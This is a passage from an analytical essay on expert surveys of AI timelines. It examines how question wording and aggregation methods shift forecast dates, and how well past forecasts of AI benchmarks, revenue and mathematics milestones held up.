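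Averaging also brings the date forward in the fixed-probabilities group. Fewer than half of these people gave a 50% date of year 17 or earlier, but the group's average probability for year 17 was already 50%. The people who gave the earlier dates must therefore have been further above 50% in that year, on average, than the others were below it.

### Every task or every occupation

Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moves the date even more. In the 2016 survey, the 50% date for full automation of labour was 75 years later than the one for HLMI. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

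If anything, the forecast date for machines doing every occupation should be earlier than the date for every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too.

The gap doesn't come from the averaging, because it is just as obvious in the raw answers from 2023.

| | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
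|---|---|---|
| Middle answer for years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Middle answer for the chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Middle answer for the chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Mean answer for the chance within 20 years | 34.7% | 12.3% |

Only the HLMI question ruled out a major disruption to science, but a rough calculation suggests that this difference explains little of the gap. For it alone to lower the mean chance within 20 years from 34.7% to 12.3%, respondents would have to think such a disruption had about a 65% chance of happening in that time, and few are likely to be that pessimistic.

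The preceding questions may matter more. Respondents dated full automation only after dating several occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to become automatable. For that one, they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by science and health care. Someone who has just decided that machines won't be able to replace research scientists until 2100 can't consistently expect full automation in 2050, while someone who goes straight to the HLMI question may never think of a difficult case. If so, the later dates for full automation may reflect more thought.

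But the question about the last occupation can't explain everything. In Grace and colleagues' chart of the 2023 results, surgeons and AI researchers become automatable after HLMI, and respondents dated those two occupations before they had to think of one that would be among the last. Together, the answers imply that machines will do every task better than people before they can do a surgeon's job.

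The word "occupation" may itself lead to later dates. It brings to mind a whole job, with clients, colleagues and legal responsibilities, and perhaps makes respondents wonder whether anyone would hire a machine to do it. Both survey questions told respondents to ignore adoption, but this is easy to forget. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", even though the survey's definition excludes deployment.

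All of these explanations are more plausible if respondents had no firm beliefs to begin with. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive. Most of the others probably worked out an answer on the spot, using whatever the question brought to mind. Nobody answered both questions, but the two groups were random samples of the same researchers, so many would presumably have given answers that contradicted each other if they had been asked both.

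Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the way to human-level performance the area had come in that time, then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median estimate was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. However, most areas of AI could reach human level while machines were still worse than people at many tasks, so the estimate doesn't show which date is better.

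A future survey could separate the explanations by asking some people about full automation without the list of occupations and others about HLMI after the list.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives only three combinations of year and probability. Grace and colleagues turn these into a single date in three steps:

1. They remove unusable answers, such as those in which the probability of a milestone falls as time passes, and replace "never" with 100 million years.
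2. They fit a curve to each respondent's three points.
3. They average the curves and find the 50% point.

Researchers can use the curves to combine answers from people who named years with answers from people who gave probabilities. They can also compare surveys from different years, even though "within 20 years" meant 2042 in one survey and 2043 in the next.

Each fitted curve is a gamma distribution, which rises from zero towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve, so it can pass through any two of a respondent's three points but usually not all three. The fit minimises the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities, and in the worst cases it matches two points exactly and misses the third. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey (odds of 9 to 1), but the fitted curve gave 99.98% (about 5,000 to 1).

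Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He replaced the gamma distributions with curves he designed to pass through all three points, and also tried several standard alternatives, but the aggregate hardly changed. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he still doesn't fully understand why.

Averaging the probabilities in each year also keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the result, as they can when the years themselves are averaged. Among people who named years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years. About three "never" answers from the roughly 390 people in this group would be enough to produce a figure like that.

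### Taking the median instead of the mean

Adamczewski also took the median probability in each year instead of the mean. The table shows how much this can change the result, using five imaginary respondents.

| | By 2040 | By 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| Their probabilities | 0%, 0%, 5%, 40%, 90% | 5%, 60%, 95%, 100%, 100% |
| Mean | 27% | 72% |
| Median | 5% | 95% |

The real answers follow the same pattern. A few people who expect the milestone soon pull the mean probability above the median for early years, and a few who think it will take centuries pull it below the median for later years. The median curve starts lower, rises more steeply and ends higher than the mean curve, which makes the group look more certain.

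The effect is strongest for full automation. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave probabilities near zero, many gave probabilities near 100%, and fewer were in between. On the mean curve, the chance of full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843. If more than a fifth of respondents give a milestone almost no chance by some year, the mean can't reach 80% by then, however sure everyone else is.

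Neither method is clearly right. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same result whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability.

He also considered taking the geometric mean of people's odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. The ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%. If the lower estimate drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean barely changes, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. However, many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the combined result under this method.

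He avoided this by capping extreme answers, but the result then depended heavily on the cap. The ordinary mean behaved roughly as if every probability below 10% were 10% and every one above 90% were 90%. He finds this hard to defend, since half the respondents were explicitly thinking about 10% and 90% chances.

### One date for both questions

Adamczewski's most consequential change was to pool the HLMI and full-automation answers, giving the two questions equal weight.

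| Calculation | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The published 50% date for full automation was 2116, not 2110, so even rerunning the published method moved it by six years.

Almost all of the change from 2047 to 2073 comes from pooling. When Adamczewski keeps the questions separate, his method gives nearly the same 50% dates as the published one. Taking the median mainly affects the 20% and 80% dates.

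He favors pooling the answers because the two questions ask about essentially the same thing and readers will remember only one date anyway. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. Researchers who answered the full automation question have had almost no influence on what people think the experts expect.

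One could object that 2073 averages two incompatible answers, and that it would be more honest to say the experts have no stable opinion. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already combine people who named years with people who gave probabilities, and that those groups disagree too. This is a good argument for treating both wordings the same way, but it doesn't show that 2073 is more accurate than 2047. The date for full automation may be the better guide if the list of occupations made people think harder, but the HLMI date may be better if the list made them think about adoption. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence that pooling is an improvement.

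He is much more confident that a summary should show how much the respondents disagree. The middle half of his pooled probabilities ran from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. In a single sentence, he would say that the experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

Wording can have a far larger effect on small probabilities. In research the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of unlikely events such as being struck by lightning. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the first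 figure is 750,000 times the second.

The two versions differed in both format and examples, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. People may also use percentages loosely. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might write 1% or 5% because 0.00001% looks strange, while a list of rare events makes one in a million seem like an ordinary answer.

According to Grace and colleagues, the people in this comparison were college graduates, not AI experts, and researchers who use statistics at work may be less easily swayed. But AI researchers' answers about extinction aren't fully coherent either. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one group for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and another group for the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI. The median answer was 5% to the first question and 10% to the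 second, although the second outcome can't be more likely because it is only one way for the first to happen.

One of the institute's LEAP report authors replied to the criticism by saying that very low probabilities are a special measurement problem, different from the general effect of phrasing. That seems fair, since an example about lightning is unlikely to change a 50% date for HLMI by a factor of thousands.

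### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP also had a wording problem, in the question behind the institute's reported 23% chance of rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match, which is different from asking how likely each scenario is.

The difference is easy to miss, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The share she should expect on average is

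0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

This is also her best answer because the institute scores her by squared error. If it scored her by absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely result. Both answers differ from her actual probability of 23%.

The same calculation also works in reverse. An expert who made these assumptions and answered 23% would put the chance of rapid progress at only about 4%.

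Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. Titotal suspects that many instead gave their probability of each scenario, and one superforecaster said he had. The 23% probably combines answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

The institute chose this wording partly so that it could score the forecasts against the panel's 2030 vote. Ezra Karger, who worked on the report, also argued that the question was useful even for someone who would call progress rapid whatever happened, because that person would have to think about what colleagues would say. Titotal accepts the need for questions that can be scored, but recommends also asking for the probability directly.

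By early December 2025, about three weeks after the first criticism appeared, the institute had corrected the report. Karger said the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings, each of which draws on several pieces of evidence. Titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

The correction doesn't address another complaint, that the scenarios may have influenced the answers. Even the "slow" scenario had AI systems handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots making coffee in some homes. Panellists who expected much less progress still had to treat "slow" as the closest match, and the label may have made their own view seem extreme. A co-author of the report replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Nobody can measure the effect without a second version of the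 question.

In a later round, in April and May 2026, panellists gave timelines for the "rapid AI progress" scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

### What unstable answers imply

Wording wouldn't move the date by decades if most respondents already had a settled date in mind. The instability doesn't show that they copy one another, and the large difference between the two groups shows that most weren't simply repeating the previous survey's date of 2060. A researcher in 2023 who had memorised that date would have given 37 years as the time until a 50% chance in one version of the HLMI question, and a little over 50% as the chance within 40 years in the other, so her date would have been the same either way. Still, people without a settled view may be easier to influence, so a familiar date could have moved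 their answers partly towards it.

AI Impacts keeps every version of its questions from one survey to the next, so readers can compare answers to the same question over time. Among people who named years, the average 50% date for HLMI, excluding the most extreme answers, was 12.5 years closer in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval from 8 to 17 years. For full automation, it was 37.5 years closer, with an interval from 13 to 62 years.

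Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait fell by about 35% on both questions, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for full automation. Researchers may not have a firm idea of the date, but they seem to have begun expecting faster progress, whichever question they answered. Between 2016 and 2022, the two dates moved in opposite directions, so they don't clearly show how opinion changed.

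Comparisons between groups also remain valid if everyone faces the same mix of questions. A difference in wording can't explain why, in the 2023 survey, respondents educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

Comparing dates from surveys that worded the question differently is much riskier. If one survey asks for years and another for probabilities, their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could be 17 years apart even if the respondents hold the same views.

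## AI forecasts that have come due

Some of the dates forecast in the AI surveys have now passed, so people can check them against what happened. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, experts estimated when 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing Python code, would become feasible. Levermore (2023) scored these estimates in February 2023, about six and a half years later.

The survey called a task "feasible" if a leading laboratory could do it within a year. Outsiders can't observe this, so Levermore counted a task as met if an AI system had publicly done it by February 2023. He compared these results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, which gives the laboratories a year to do the work.

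He estimated from the median answers that the researchers had expected about 9 tasks to be feasible by then, and he counted 10 that were. The totals could be close even if the researchers were wrong about which tasks would be feasible. Their Brier score, which measures accuracy task by task, was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

### Scoring one task

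The researchers' median answers gave AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code within 3 years, a 50% chance within 10 years and a 90% chance within 20 years. Levermore checked after 5.5 years and scored the forecast as 10%, rounding down to the nearest probability the researchers had given. He judged that AI could write good Python code, so the squared error was (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

A straight line between the two dates instead gives a probability of about 24% and a squared error of 0.57. If the 10% date was still in the future, Levermore rounded the probability up to 10%.

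The table sorts his 32 tasks by their rounded probabilities.

| Rounded probability | Tasks | Judged met | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| **All** | **32** | **10** | **6.80** |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives the score of 0.21. Most of the total comes from six tasks that the researchers had thought unlikely.

Levermore thought his rounding was unfair to the researchers, but it makes little difference overall. Using straight lines between the dates instead gives a score of about 0.22. The researchers then do better on tasks like Python, but worse on tasks like winning at the video game Angry Birds, which AI still hadn't done and where their probability rises from 50% to 80%.

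### Stretching and shuffling the dates

Levermore also calculated what the score would have been if the researchers had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long. The last column of the table shows the results of the same calculation using straight lines instead of rounding.

| Forecasts | Levermore's score | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.23 |
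| As given | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

(He gives 0.26 in his summary and 0.27 in the main text.) The real forecasts score better with or without the rounding, but their lead is much smaller without it. With only 32 tasks, a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 is very weak evidence that the researchers' dates were better than later ones.

To test whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first, Levermore shuffled their forecasts randomly among the tasks. He tried only one shuffle, which raised the score to 0.31 (lower is better) and overstated the real forecasts' advantage. Under his rounding rule, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts.

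Someone who gave every task a 30% chance would also have scored about 0.21, but would have needed to know in advance that about three in ten tasks would be met. The researchers judged that overall pace well, though there is little evidence that they could tell which tasks would come first.

#### Judgement calls

Levermore calls his verdicts "somewhat subjective" and gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks met. He judged, for example, that AI could not yet get high marks for a high school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a magazine article about the same 32 tasks, says AI began writing such essays in 2022. Changing that verdict would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

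The article still reaches the same overall conclusion as Levermore, that the researchers had got the pace of progress "just right".

### Ten years after the survey

By the middle of 2026, the median 50% dates for 28 of the 32 tasks had passed. If the researchers were well calibrated, at least about half of those 28 should be feasible. Levermore had already counted ten of them as feasible in 2023, but nobody seems to have published a new scoring of the full list since.

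The table checks five of the tasks. These have fairly clear evidence and may not be typical, so the table is only an illustration.

| Task | Median 50% date | What happened | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by early 2023 | Too early |
| Folding laundry as well as people | Around the start of 2022 | Not by early 2023 | Too early |
| Getting high marks for a high school essay | 2023 | Arguably in 2022 | About right |
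| Generating a video from a photograph | 2026 | By February 2023 | Too late |
| Winning the Putnam competition | 2051 | Arguably in 2025 | Much too late |

The Putnam is a mathematics competition for North American university students. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student had scored 90. The company tested its own model, and the problems had been public for a year, so this is weaker evidence than a win in a live competition. Even so, the result came years before 2031, the year by which the researchers had given the milestone a 10% chance.

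Respondents to later surveys kept predicting future dates for tasks that AI could arguably already do. AI Impacts reused most of its questions, so its 2023 respondents gave new dates for tasks like writing Python code, which Levermore had counted as achieved eight months earlier.

Some respondents may not have known what the latest systems could do, or may have had a higher standard in mind. The method also gives even a finished task a future date, because the question asks how many years the task will take and the curve for each answer starts at zero on the day of the survey.

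### A tournament that began in 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions. The first three are about scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

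| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. As single forecasts, the experts' answer would still get a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

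Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Members of the public did far worse than either group. Both groups overestimated progress in some green technologies, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts, but it did not beat a simple rule predicting that current trends would continue. Many of the questions favored that rule because they were about things that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, so this result doesn't show that extrapolating trends is always the best way to forecast AI.

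### LEAP's first results

The institute's standing panel, LEAP, has forecast progress over a much more recent period. One question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model without external tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

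A reader's comment under the institute's article makes the jump look less dramatic. The set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five correct answers. When the panel got the question, the top four models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to that total. Luck matters a lot with so few problems. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time.

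Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53% instead of 33%. He may have used results from a different set of problems. The median forecast for 2026 was too low under either figure.

#### How long a task AI can do

Another question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The table shows the median forecasts.

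| Group | Record by the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that this exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two medians.

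The expert median implied that the record would double about every seven months, but it doubled in less than three weeks because METR measured a much better model. A record like this rises in jumps, so a forecast can look too high one week and too low the next. Still, the experts' 3.4 hours would be an overestimate only if the record rose by less than 18 minutes in the rest of the year.

The superforecasters expected AI to reach eight hours two years sooner than the experts did. They don't always expect slower progress than the experts, although they underestimated it by more on the tournament's AI questions.

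### Forecasters who chose to take part

A survey of 421 people by AI Digest, a website about AI, produced better forecasts. Most respondents found it through social media or a newsletter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. About three-quarters of the respondents said they had experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

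The table shows their forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
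| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on two of the benchmarks, somewhat high on one and too low on the other two. It was far off on revenue and too high on public concern.

#### A good median from two bad ones

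The median FrontierMath forecast was accurate, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of about 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

Epoch AI found that the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high. About a third of the forecasters answered before the announcement, according to figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right, but it would have been wrong if everyone had answered a month earlier or a month later.

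Combining the forecasts still helped, because the two groups erred in opposite directions, but the benefit depended on when people happened to answer.

#### An old number in the question

The revenue question gave $4.7 billion as the starting value, but the OpenAI part of that figure was from August 2024. By December, the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. Forecasters who started from $4.7 billion would have forecast too little revenue even if they were right about growth.

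The old starting value explains some of the error. The median forecast was 3.4 times that value, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion. That is still more than $8 billion below the result, so the forecasters also underestimated growth. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

#### Confidence intervals

Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, which is close to the intended 80%. For revenue, only 58% did. But fewer than half of the forecasters gave valid ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

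Another group of volunteers did worse. Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the answer. On a question about a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them. People interested enough in AI to volunteer for a survey about it can still misjudge their own uncertainty.

### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

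Todd concludes that almost everyone, himself included, underestimated how fast AI would progress over the last 18 months. As a member of LEAP, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The comparison with the 94% score isn't exact, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 correction for errors in 42% of the problems.

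In most of his other examples, the forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most people expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it helped with 5.7%.

Todd says he erred because progress sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether this would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. His choice was reasonable at the time, because the same forecasts might have looked too high if the faster progress had been temporary.

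#### What he counted

His conclusion that forecasters underestimated AI depends partly on which questions he used. He mostly compares forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue, which have grown quickly. He also mentions that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth so far, but those forecasts have little influence on his conclusion.

He published his comparison in October 2026, but several of the forecasts were for the end of the year. As with the early check of Japan's 1992 forecasts, it could already reveal if these forecasts were too low, but not if they were too high.

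Bolder forecasters have a different record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI development speeds up dramatically by 2027, and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd puts the pace at 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

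*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. The failures included a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for being loud are weak evidence about forecasters in general, but they show how easily a different list of questions could support the opposite conclusion.

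Todd's conclusion still looks right for most experts and superforecasters on benchmarks. Both groups underestimated AI on all four benchmarks and competitions in the table, and the tournament's organisers set the questions in 2022, before anyone knew which ones forecasters would get wrong. Even the volunteers who expected HLMI by 2030 underestimated revenue. Todd's conclusion is weaker for AI's effects on everyday life.

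### A major problem in mathematics

The largest error so far may be in a forecast about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median forecast was about 2054.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The forecast is therefore probably wrong by decades, but mathematicians haven't formally validated the result, and Todd says doing so could take several years.

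In an independent project called First Proof, mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published and graded the answers. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in June, in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that the best system solved six and that the systems did not match top mathematicians. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

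A score of six out of ten in June is a reason to wait for the experts' judgment before counting September's claim of a major proof as a success. The score doesn't rule out such a proof, since a different system may have produced it.

The researchers' forecast may be too late even if the proof has a mistake, because Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. It is a matter of judgement whether any of these is major enough to meet the survey's wording, and many of the proofs are too new for mathematicians to have checked thoroughly.

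#### Other forecasts of the same milestone

Other groups gave earlier dates, but for different milestones. LEAP surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, and the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (LEAP, 2025). An earlier date makes sense because helping to solve a problem is easier than solving it.

The forecasting website Metaculus has a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires AI to solve the problem independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Even so, the median forecast was December 2035, almost two decades before the researchers' date. Only 17 people had made forecasts, and they could update them as AI improved, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two groups.

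Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would reach the milestone by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

### From benchmarks to HLMI

The volunteers in AI Digest's survey were about right in their benchmark forecasts, and their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030. The AI Futures Project considers the argument that AI is therefore "naively" on track for HLMI in 2030, since forecasters who are good at predicting benchmark scores might also be good at predicting HLMI.

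This argument would support later dates for HLMI just as well. Epoch AI compared survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group forecast the benchmark results slightly more accurately, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

Two people can expect the same benchmark results but different dates for HLMI because they disagree about what those results imply. Suppose Anna and Ben both expect AI to solve nearly every FrontierMath problem by 2027. Anna expects HLMI in 2030 because she thinks a system this good will soon be able to do any job. Ben expects it in 2055 because he thinks most jobs need skills that no mathematics test measures. If AI solves nearly all the problems by 2027, both will have been right about FrontierMath, but the result won't show whose HLMI date is better.

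In the tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. That result concerns risk, not the date of HLMI, and 38 questions may be too few to detect a weak correlation. Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over longer periods.

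The 2016 survey shows that accuracy on narrow tasks may have little to do with accuracy on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Its respondents judged the pace of progress on narrow tasks well for the first six years, but those results gave no sign that respondents to later surveys would move the date for HLMI almost two decades earlier.

#### Many tests of the same thing

Results on different benchmarks also aren't independent evidence. Epoch AI suggests that scores on the five benchmarks in its analysis rise together because they partly measure the same general ability. A better model usually improves at mathematics, programming and computer tasks at once.

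The formula for the equivalent number of independent forecasters also applies to benchmarks. As an illustration, if forecast errors on five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the five benchmarks would be equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent tests.

Of the six 2016 tasks that AI could do despite a rounded probability of 10%, four were writing Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions without known answers, and explaining its moves in a game. Better language models helped with all four, so here too the researchers may have made one mistake about language models rather than four separate ones.

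Whether the outcomes were independent matters even more for the tournament. The superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000, which would be overwhelming evidence of bad forecasting. But if the same advances caused all of them, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That would still be a poor result, but it should be counted as something much closer to one large surprise than to four.

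More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The answer depends on one person's opinion, but the question is closer to that of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than any benchmark score is.

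## Do AI researchers herd? What the evidence can and cannot show

No published study seems to have tested directly whether the AI researchers who answer surveys herd. The evidence is indirect and comes from how the surveys work, how widely the answers vary and how the headline dates have moved.

### Reasons to doubt strong herding

The AI Impacts surveys lack most of the conditions that in theory produce herding or exaggeration. Answers are confidential, respondents can't see each other's answers in the same round, and there is no prize for the best forecast.

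A researcher could still sincerely adopt a date she has read somewhere, but the range of answers suggests a limit to how often this happens. The middle half of the answers in Adamczewski's pooled results ran from 1% to 60% for 2048, and answers to a single question vary almost as much. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, about 15% of respondents said 4% or less and about 15% said 75% or more.

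The herding formula gives a rough limit on how much weight some individuals could have given the previous survey's date. Suppose everyone in 2023 took a weighted average of their own date and that survey's 2060, which was 37 years away. Someone who answered "seven years" can't have given 2060 more than 19% of the weight, because 0.19 × 37 is already about seven years and their own estimate can't be in the past. About 15% of the people who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI said seven years or less. The median answer was 20 years, so half of the group can't have given 2060 more than 54% of the weight. These limits still allow a lot of borrowing, especially among people who gave later dates.

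Researchers might also copy the people around them instead of the whole field, which could produce separate camps. Answers about full automation by 2080 or 2100 form two clusters, but Adamczewski found no split for HLMI. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the two questions at random, so camps of like-minded colleagues should have shown up in both sets of answers. The split probably comes more from how people read the question about occupations.

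### Differences between groups

Researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates than those educated in North America in every AI Impacts survey from 2016 to 2023. Zhang and colleagues found the same difference in 2019. They say the Asian-educated group's timelines were 49% shorter, but their coefficients are on a logarithmic scale and imply a little under 40%. They also warn that the result wouldn't survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because the difference appears in several surveys.

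A lasting difference like this is hard to reconcile with a whole field converging on one number, but it doesn't rule out imitation within each group. There is also no good evidence that the gap is closing. It was 44 years in 2016 and 11 years in 2023, but the 2016 figure compares the Asian-educated group with North Americans, while the 2023 figure compares it with everyone else.

Company and academic researchers differ too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one and nine were academics. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research, while the academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants also said that colleagues at similar institutions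 tended to share their views.

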